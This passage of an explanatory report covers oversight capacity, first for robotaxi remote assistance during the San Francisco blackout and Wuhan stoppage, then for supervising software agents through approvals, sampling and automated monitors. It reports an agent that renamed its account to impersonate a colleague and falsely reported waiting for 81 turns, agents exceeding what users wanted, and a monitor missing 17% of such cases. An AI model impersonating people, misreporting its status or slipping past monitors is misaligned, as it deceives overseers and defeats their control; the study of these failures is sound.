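### Reducing speed, scope and authority in stages

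A car can make similar reductions while it keeps moving. Speed is how fast it goes, scope is which roads and tasks it takes on, and authority is which decisions it may make alone. Here is how a robotaxi might reduce all three, with limits that its operator would adjust after testing:

| Stage | Trigger | Speed | Scope | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Everything works | Up to 15 m/s | The whole service area | Plans its own route and turns |
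| Slower | Reliable view falls to 25 m on a wet road | Up to 10 m/s | As normal | As normal |
| Narrower | One of two power supplies fails | Up to 10 m/s | Finishes the trip if it can park within 10 minutes | No turns across oncoming traffic |
| Parking | The 10 minutes run out, or another part fails | Up to 5 m/s | The nearest suitable parking place | May only drive to that place and park |
| Stopped | The car can't confirm a clear path | 0 | None | May call for help, but needs a person's approval to move |

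A car that has lost some of its equipment should drive slowly enough to stop within the distance its remaining sensors can see. On a wet road, the braking table gives a stopping distance of 25 metres at 10 metres per second, so a car that can see only 25 metres ahead should go no faster than that, and slower if its sensors can overestimate distance. If it can see only 7.5 metres ahead, the limit falls to 5 metres per second.

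A damaged car should drive only in conditions it can still handle. Kröger and Brettin describe proposals for defining a restricted set of driving conditions for such a car in advance, and for adding small sets with their own limits, such as a lower speed when it is freezing. The car can then follow tested limits instead of improvising.

A car that has lost its backup power supply needs a time limit even if it is driving normally. Suppose the remaining supply fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it fails is 1 in 60,000 during a ten-minute drive to a parking place and 1 in 1,000 over a ten-hour shift. The short drive may well be worth the risk, but finishing the shift is 60 times as risky. If whatever disabled the first supply, such as flooding, could also disable the remaining one, the car should go straight to the parking stage.

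Reducing authority is harder, because it can move work to the overseer. If a fault means that an agent needs help every 60 seconds instead of every 300, and each request takes 30 seconds, the fan-out falls from 11 to 3. Where possible, the designer should remove a decision instead of referring it to a person. For example, a car that is barred from turning across oncoming traffic can go round the block. If it had to request permission for each turn instead, it would get stuck when nobody answered, and an unreliable link may already be the reason for the restriction.

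The car should reduce its capability automatically but restore it more cautiously. It can slow down as soon as its view gets worse, since slowing down unnecessarily usually does little harm. Before it returns to normal operation, it should show that the cause has gone, not just that the warning has stopped. Kröger and Brettin report that an international standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires human interaction before a car resumes operation after a minimal risk condition. That is sensible for a car that stopped because of a fault, but it also means that every such stop gives someone another task. A car that has only slowed down for rain can speed up by itself once its view has stayed clear for a set time, so the overseer can attend to the cars that have stopped.

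## When many agents need help at the same moment

A robotaxi that has stopped, or can't determine how to proceed, can request advice from a person. Companies call this service remote assistance. The assistants respond to the car's requests but generally don't drive it. A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the requests come at different times, but a power cut or a storm can cause hundreds of cars to request help at once.

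### How many assistants a fleet has

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes how its assistants help its cars. The assistants wait for requests rather than watching particular cars, and the car can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 per assistant.

Two Chinese companies have reported similar or lower ratios. According to the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen (2026), which cites a newsletter that follows the companies' investor calls, WeRide had 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and Pony.ai had 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had only three. Waymo's ratio has probably changed since February, because its fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 vehicles by August (Small, 2026). With the same 70 assistants, that would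 be about 57 vehicles each.

These ratios are easy to misread. Waymo's 43 is the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked, divided by everyone on duty. Some of those people belong to a team that handles crashes and talks to the emergency services, so they aren't always free for ordinary questions. The figure also leaves out the roadside crews who collect cars that can't move.

The ratio doesn't include how often the cars need help or how long each answer takes. If 43 cars each need 30 seconds of help once an hour, their assistant is busy 36% of the time. If they need it every 20 minutes, the work would take 108% of the assistant's time. The rise in WeRide's ratio from 10 vehicles to 40 could therefore mean that its cars need less help, that its operators are busier, or that the cars wait longer.

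### What companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's summary of the answers, reports that none would disclose how often people help their vehicles, which is the number missing from the calculation above.

They were more willing to discuss network delay, the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant:

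| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, Philippines centres | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its operators may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. For a car standing at a junction waiting for advice, a quarter-second delay matters much less than the wait for a free assistant, which would be 480 times as long if it lasted two minutes.

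Markey had also asked about that wait, including the worst case. Waymo replied that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. It gave no worst case, although slow answers had left some of its cars stopped at junctions two months earlier. Waymo's letter was published with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, which Interiano (2026) wrote for the driverless truck company Aurora.

Waymo argued that publishing the number of requests would reveal little, because its cars resolve most of them before anyone answers, and would help competitors. The first point is reasonable, since a raw count would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. Waymo could instead publish how many requests people answered and how long the slowest answers took, which would let a city judge how close the service is to its limit.

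Accuracy matters as well as speed. Markey's office also cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo had told Markey that its cars are designed to refuse unsafe suggestions, but this one didn't. An assistant hurrying through a long queue could make more such mistakes.

### The San Francisco blackout

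On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day:

- **Noon:** The first lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they can proceed. For several hours, they had no notable trouble.
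- **About 3 pm:** Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions while they waited.
- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and, under the commission's definition, could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, Waymo's staff or others had to collect the car.

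Waymo cautions that not all of these stops happened at unlit traffic lights. Some cars may have stopped because of heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour or an obstruction such as a stationary vehicle. The total therefore doesn't show how many cars blocked junctions because nobody answered their requests for help.

The 96% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away counts as a success. City supervisors later asked how long the cars had obstructed traffic, and Waymo's representatives declined to answer, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's report on a March 2026 hearing.

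The city's account of the day is harsher than Waymo's. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, but SFCTA counted at least three that hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

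The two sides also disagree about when the trouble began. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that problems with the cars started almost immediately. According to The Voice of San Francisco, she testified that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that it hadn't paused at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The power company's estimates of when the lights would return had also been too optimistic.

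Waymo's cars could usually handle a dark traffic light. The company's earlier statement, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that they had crossed more than 7,000 that day. Waymo had adopted the confirmation checks as an early precaution and was adapting them to a larger fleet. Checks that take a few minutes of staff time a day in a small fleet can overwhelm the assistants of a large one, even if the cars drive no worse.

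### How the queue grows

Waymo hasn't published its request rates, so this example uses assumed numbers. Suppose one assistant serves 40 cars, and each car sends one request an hour that takes 30 seconds to answer. The assistant then has 20 minutes of work an hour and is busy a third of the time.

Then the lights fail, and each car sends a request every five minutes instead. The 40 cars now send eight requests a minute, but the assistant can answer only two, so the backlog grows by six a minute at first. The earlier formula for waiting time no longer applies, because it works only when demand is below capacity.

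The growth slows because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. If each car drives for five minutes after an answer before it needs another, the number of stopped cars rises roughly like this:

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars driving | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 21 | 19 |
| 10 | 14 | 26 |
| 15 | 11 | 29 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 |

Eventually, three-quarters of the fleet is standing still. Each car waits about 14.5 minutes for 30 seconds of help, then drives for five minutes and stops again. The assistant works at full speed throughout. If the lights came back after 15 minutes and the cars returned to one question an hour, the assistant would still need about 18 minutes to clear the queue.

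A larger pool of assistants can absorb some surges. Suppose 70 assistants share 2,800 cars, and 800 of those cars are in a blackout. If each of the 800 sends a help request every ten minutes, the whole fleet needs about 57 assistants, so 70 are enough. If each sends one every five minutes, the fleet needs 97. Cars in cities with working lights would then wait too, unless the company reserved some assistants for them.

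### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese internet company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at about 9 pm. They said that more than 100 cars had halted because of a "system malfunction" and that nobody was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Police gave no further explanation, and Baidu did not immediately comment.

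Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the emergency button, heard that help was on its way, and eventually got out without it.

The most specific explanation comes from 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese news site Phoenix 100 days after the cars stopped. It attributes the stoppage to lost communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that stopped each car where it was. The commentary names no source for this, so the cause remains unconfirmed. A faulty software update, for example, could also stop many cars on the same evening.

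The commentary differs from the police account in other ways. It puts the number of cars at 80 to 100 and describes several rear-end collisions, which could have happened without injuries. It also reports that one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, that neither the emergency button nor the car's phone brought effective help, and that traffic police had to rescue people. In July, the service in Wuhan was still suspended, and most of the cars were parked under covers.

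If the explanation is right, each car may have followed its fallback exactly as written. Stopping in the lane might have been tolerable for a single car with a broken radio, since other drivers could go round it and staff could collect it. But when every car depends on the same cloud platform, one failure stops them all at once, leaving far more cars than staff can collect.

### An overloaded assistant and a missing one

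In San Francisco, by Waymo's account, the cars' requests got through but the answers came late. More assistants or fewer requests would have helped. If Wuhan's cars lost their cloud connection, extra assistants could not have reached them. The cars would have needed onboard equipment and software that could take them to a better stopping place without advice.

An overload is also harder for a car to detect, because the heartbeats continue even when every assistant is busy. The car therefore needs a second timer that starts when it sends a question.

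Aurora's trucks use the same fallback for a lost connection and a busy assistant. Interiano said that if an assistant doesn't respond for any reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that its cars can drive on to find a place to pull over if they lose contact with assistants. But its filing on the blackout said that a car with a question about a dark traffic light waits until someone answers. By that description, a Waymo car could have a better fallback for a lost connection than for a busy assistant.

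A surge in requests for help can coincide with lost connections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests and doesn't mention the networks, so it is unclear whether lost connections contributed.

### Reducing the demand for help

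The most direct remedy is to give the cars the information they would otherwise ask for. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said at the March hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out" at dark traffic lights. Waymo was more cautious in its filing, where it said only that the system reduces the number of requests.

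In the example with 40 cars, even if the message prevented three-quarters of the requests, the assistant would still be busy every minute, with a queue. In the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cited, people did worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. To keep the assistant below that level, the message would have to prevent about 83% of the requests.

Any mistake in a message to the whole fleet also reaches every car. If the message makes the cars too confident, they may drive into a junction where a police officer is directing traffic by hand. The cars should therefore still be able to ask about anything unusual besides the dark traffic light.

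Grouping identical questions, like combining alerts that share a cause, is a more limited version of the same idea. An assistant could confirm once that the light at a junction is out, and the software could send the answer to every car waiting there. This works for facts that stay true for a while, but not for whether the junction is clear, because that answer changes every few seconds and is different for each car.

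Waymo has also set up alerts for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic lights, which give staff a little more time. In the example, almost half of the cars have stopped within five minutes, so an alert has to come sooner and lead straight to an action, such as marking the region. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge in questions and the suspension. The lights had begun failing five hours before the surge, so the outage itself would have given a much earlier warning.

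### Making better use of the people available

Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created such a system. Triage doesn't shorten the queue, but a car blocking a fire engine can get help before one waiting in a quiet street.

To rank the requests properly, the company has to know which cars are blocking something important, and emergency workers on the scene are the most likely to know. During the blackout they couldn't get through, because the surge that delayed answers to the cars also delayed answers on the hotline. The hotline therefore needs staff who don't also answer the cars.

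Reserve staff would address the shortage directly. After the blackout, Missy Cummings, who wrote the study of fan-out and waiting time with Mitchell, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail. At the March hearing, supervisor Bilal Mahmood also called for a workforce that could expand in an emergency.

In the example, keeping each assistant busy less than 70% of the time during the surge would take six people instead of one. Few companies would pay five extra people to sit idle all year, but they could train other employees in advance and call them in when needed. Waymo, for instance, would have to train them beforehand because its assistants must pass a test for each type of request they handle. Even trained employees need time to reach their desks, and the fleet can stall within minutes.

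Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and responds by adding staff, moving requests to another centre or reducing the number of robotaxis available. The last response is sensible because it ties the size of the fleet to the help available at that moment instead of to an average staffing ratio.

### Suspending the service

A company that can't add staff quickly enough has to take cars off the road. In the example, the assistant could handle only seven of the 40 cars during the surge while staying below 70% busy. Halving the fleet would still leave twice as much work as one person can do, so a modest reduction won't prevent a queue if the remaining cars keep requesting help every five minutes.

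The company also has to act early, because a car returning to the depot still has to cross dark junctions and may send a human a question at each one. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. This avoids sending every car across the city at once, but it requires enough safe parking nearby.

Suspending service too readily has drawbacks too. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who proposed a minimum standard for safe stops, accepts that keeping robotaxis away from major events could help for a while. But he argued in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) that a city can't rely on a transport service that disappears whenever conditions are hard, since a janitor still has to get home at night and a technician still has to reach the emergency room. Waymo also reports that its cars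 have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, sending its passengers to other cars could increase their risk.

### The disruptions of July and November 2026

By the summer of 2026, Waymo had told the city and the state about its changes. On 4 July, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for a fireworks show, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards. More than 30 blocked the show's only parking area for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others were stopped in traffic lanes.

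Waymo's stalled cars were one of several causes of the gridlock. The Golden Gate Bridge was closed, and more people than expected had driven into the city. Uber blamed Waymo in a letter to city supervisors, but Uber is a competitor. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things" (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had added to the congestion.

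A message about dark traffic lights would have helped little in a traffic jam. Many people in the area also reported losing phone service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once even if communications work. Waymo hasn't published how many requests its cars sent that night or how long they waited, so outsiders can't tell which problem was worse.

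Some of the stuck cars ran out of battery, and Waymo had to have them towed. A car in a jam should therefore leave for a parking place before its battery gets too low. Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff hadn't worked as designed. If so, emergency workers had trouble moving cars by hand when remote help was least dependable.

Robotaxis can also block one another. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first in a line of them can't determine how to proceed, those behind it stop too. One unanswered request for help can then hold up the whole line, which is a good reason to help the front car first.

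Before the storm of 18 November, Waymo watched the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). Even so, San Francisco's mayor counted at least five cars stuck in flooded streets, and one passenger waited half an hour before remote staff got the car into the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 am.

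Waymo acted earlier before the next storm, pausing service at 4 am on 23 November because of the forecast, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It had also paused for a flash-flood warning on 25 December 2025, five days after the blackout, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Substation fires and earthquakes come without such warning, but a forecast makes the decision to pause much easier because the company can take its cars off the streets before any of them needs help.

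Five cars got stuck in November, compared with the 63 that people had to collect after the blackout, but the two events were too different to tell how much the fixes helped. Waymo had fewer cars out in November, and the flooding affected particular streets, while the blackout affected traffic lights across a third of the city. Neither the July jam nor the November storm tested whether Waymo's cars can now cross hundreds of dark junctions without requesting help.

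## Supervising many software agents

A remote assistant can often answer a robotaxi's question after looking at a camera image for a few seconds. Someone supervising software agents may have to read several hundred lines of code before answering, while other agents finish work that the supervisor must also read.

### Judging the work as well as the worker

A software agent can look healthy while its work goes wrong, whereas a drone's position, speed and battery level usually show whether it is doing its job. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A status display would have shown an agent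 waiting for an answer, which is normal, so an overseer would have had to read what the agent had done to find the mistake.

Faster agents don't reduce the time a person needs to review their work. Suppose an agent works for 45 minutes on a change that takes 15 minutes to review. The fan-out is 45/15 + 1, or four agents. If a newer model makes the same change in 15 minutes, the fan-out drops to two. The overseer reviews four changes an hour in both cases, so the amount of work a person can review is a more stable limit than the number of agents.

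A software agent can also start other agents and give each part of the job. Someone who started one agent may then be responsible for nine, without having seen the instructions the first agent gave the other eight.

### When to look

An overseer can check an agent's work at different moments:

- Advance planning: before the agent starts, the overseer sets its permissions, agrees on a plan and divides the job into small parts.
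- Approval of each action: the agent stops before a command until the overseer allows it.
- Live monitoring: the overseer follows the agent's log and interrupts if something looks wrong.
- Review of finished work: the overseer reads the result before anyone uses it.
- Sampling: the overseer reads only some of the results.

Planning takes time once per job, and it comes early enough to prevent errors from spreading. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically entered about 18% of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. An AI model made these judgements from the logs. The sample contained only failures, so the study can't show how often agents recover from early errors.

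Requiring approval for each command lets the overseer stop a harmful one before it runs, but the overseer sees only one command at a time and may not know how it fits into the whole job. Live monitoring gives more context, but only to someone who can read as fast as the agent works. Reviewing finished work lets the overseer judge the complete result, but by then it is too late to recall an email or restore a deleted file that has no backup.

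Random sampling is better for estimating how common faults are than for catching them. An overseer who reads a random tenth of the changes will see only about a tenth of the faulty ones. But if 5% of changes are faulty, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and finding one would give the overseer a reason to look more closely. To catch more faults with the same effort, the overseer can review the riskiest changes, such as those that affect payments or passwords, and sample the rest.

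### What 17 developers check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work, 12 of them daily. The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must not delete, and worked out a plan with it. They also divided large jobs into pieces they could test separately.

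The developers rarely watched an agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Some noticed trouble indirectly, for instance when a run took unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through often didn't work, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and how much they checked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on someone knowing how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code, and they had to reread it after every correction in case the agent had changed other parts.

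To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had then done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and function names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One released a feature in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier.

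One developer also gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but models with similar training may make the same ones. Tests can also miss mistakes, because they cover only the cases that a person or the agent itself thought to include.

The interviews show that experienced people use these shortcuts, but not how many errors the shortcuts miss. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed were the researchers' colleagues at Microsoft, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. All 17 were regular users, mostly at companies with generous budgets for AI. They gave their agents fairly small jobs, which may be why they saw little need for live monitoring. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and people who now leave agents working for hours may supervise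 them differently.

### From approving to interrupting

Usage records cover far more people than interviews can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

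Anthropic concludes that, as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to intervening when needed. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action can reject a bad one without interrupting. But people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions people missed. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

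Agents got less supervision per action on more difficult jobs. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of steps.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. This helps someone overseeing many agents because they don't have to notice a problem before the agent stops, although an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask.

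### What review costs

Many companies supervise their agents closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) analyses survey answers from people who build agents, covering 86 systems in regular use or on trial. In 68% of cases, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work. Every question was optional, so these percentages may come from fewer than 86 systems. The answers date from the second half of 2025, and the share with such short runs has probably fallen as agents have improved.

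Short runs limit the damage an agent can do, but they also limit how many agents a person can supervise. If each step takes 30 seconds, a ten-step run takes five minutes. If judging the result also takes five minutes, one person can keep only two agents busy.

An agent needs less review if its confidence predicts when it is likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand. The study set each system's threshold on half of the cases and used the other half to test whether the result was reliably above 76% correct.

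Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone, but they needed different amounts of review:

| System | Correct without review | Sent to a clinician | Correct among the rest | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 83.8% | 85.6% |

The figures for "correct among the rest" follow from the others. For Sonnet 5, for example:

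0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856

Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence better predicted which answers were wrong. If each review took ten minutes, 1,000 cases would take about 49 hours of a clinician's time with Sonnet 5 and 65 with GPT-5.4.

The 0.90 in the calculation is Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that clinicians would be right 90% of the time; no clinicians actually reviewed the answers. GPT-5.4 would meet the target if clinicians were right at least 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 would meet it if they were right at least 67.7% of the time. If tired clinicians were right only 75% of the time, only Sonnet 5 would meet the target.

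The amount of review also depends on how finely a system grades its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and it met the target with the required margin only when clinicians reviewed every case. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence better indicated which of its answers were correct. Yet clinicians had to review 61.9% of cases with Qwen and 33.9% with MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold sent them far more cases than the target required. A company should therefore compare systems at several targets before choosing one.

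### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

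The company reached its goal after ten months, but reviewing didn't keep up:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, because it also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number rose about ninefold.

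Reviewers commented on about as many pull requests as before, roughly three a month for the median reviewer, but approved about twice as many without comment. This suggests they had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading and handled the extra work with quick approvals.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the automated reviewers were catching what people no longer looked for. But reversals don't count faults that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. The company also let developers choose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the extra output AI caused. Their cautious estimate is an increase of about 1.5 times, with the rest due to changes that affected everyone.

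*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did, but weighting the results by contributor removed this difference. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other contributors' before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between the two groups.

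### Approval fatigue and oversight saturation

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many similar requests, sometimes even when they have time to read each one. Oversight saturation means that requests arrive faster than people can handle them, which can happen even when they are fully alert.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, the figure people are most likely to cite for approval fatigue. It presents approval fatigue as the reason for automating approvals. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether users are still paying attention. If 93% of the agent's actions are harmless, a perfectly careful user would accept 93% of requests, but so would someone who rejected a random 7% and approved the rest without reading them.

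To tell these people apart, a company needs to know whether they refused the right actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the overseer catches. It also suggests checking whether people spend less time on each request while approving just as many, or spend no longer when the work gets more complex. These tests measure attention directly, but the paper warns that they are also workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

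Saturation needs less proof because it follows from arithmetic. Suppose ten agents each take an action every ten seconds, and a person needs five seconds to check one. Together the agents take one action per second, so checking them all requires five people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of agents that work together. The record of pull requests shows that one company responded to such a shortage by letting many changes through with no human review.

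### The dispute over automated checks

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that using agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. Someone who no longer writes code gets less practice at spotting bad code, and so approves more of it. If the AI developer then trains the next model on those approvals, the training may reward work that looks convincing over work that is right. The overseer would then have weaker skills for catching mistakes that are more convincingly presented.

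Critics can reply that people will adapt, just as they learned which search results to trust. The paper answers that authorising an agent's action within a long plan requires much more attention than judging a page from a search engine.

The paper's argument is stronger on the first step than on the last. It cites research on people who use AI heavily, including findings of weaker critical thinking, but much of that research concerns tasks such as writing essays. It also relies on the interviews with 17 developers, a study that shares an author with the paper, Samir Passi. It presents the training loop as a possibility and reports no experiment showing that it happens.

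The argument for automated checks is that people can't read everything anyway. In the example with ten agents, reviewing every action would take five people. If software approves nine in ten actions, one person can review the rest in half their time. Claude Code's automatic mode uses such checks. The agent can read files and edit the current project freely, but a separate AI model checks riskier actions. If the model keeps blocking the agent, the agent stops and asks the user.

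In Anthropic's tests, this model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The test also left out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

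Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the check replaces. Anthropic considers the check much better than letting the agent do anything, but arguably worse than carefully approving every action. A person who has just approved two hundred harmless requests probably falls somewhere between these cases, and only a test with planted errors would show where.

The two sides have more in common than the paper's title suggests. The paper also recommends automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. It differs on how to use the time saved. It recommends regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between jobs, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work. A company that instead uses all the time saved to give each person more agents gets extra output now, but may later find that nobody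 can judge the cases the software escalates.

### Putting an agent in charge of other agents

A person can also supervise through a coordinating agent, which divides a job among other agents and reports the result. The person then gives one set of instructions and reads one report, however many agents do the work. But the coordinator can pass on a misunderstanding to all the other agents, and its report may leave out a problem.

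The coordinator's instructions can also carry too much authority. An agent treats a job from the coordinator as an instruction from its user, even if the real user never asked for it. Anthropic's automatic mode therefore checks a job when one agent hands it to another, and checks the second agent's actions when that agent returns the result.

Teams of agents also have trouble acting on what they find. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, or about 60 runs.

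In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested a possible explanation called diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They gave the same jobs, without human supervision, to single agents and to teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

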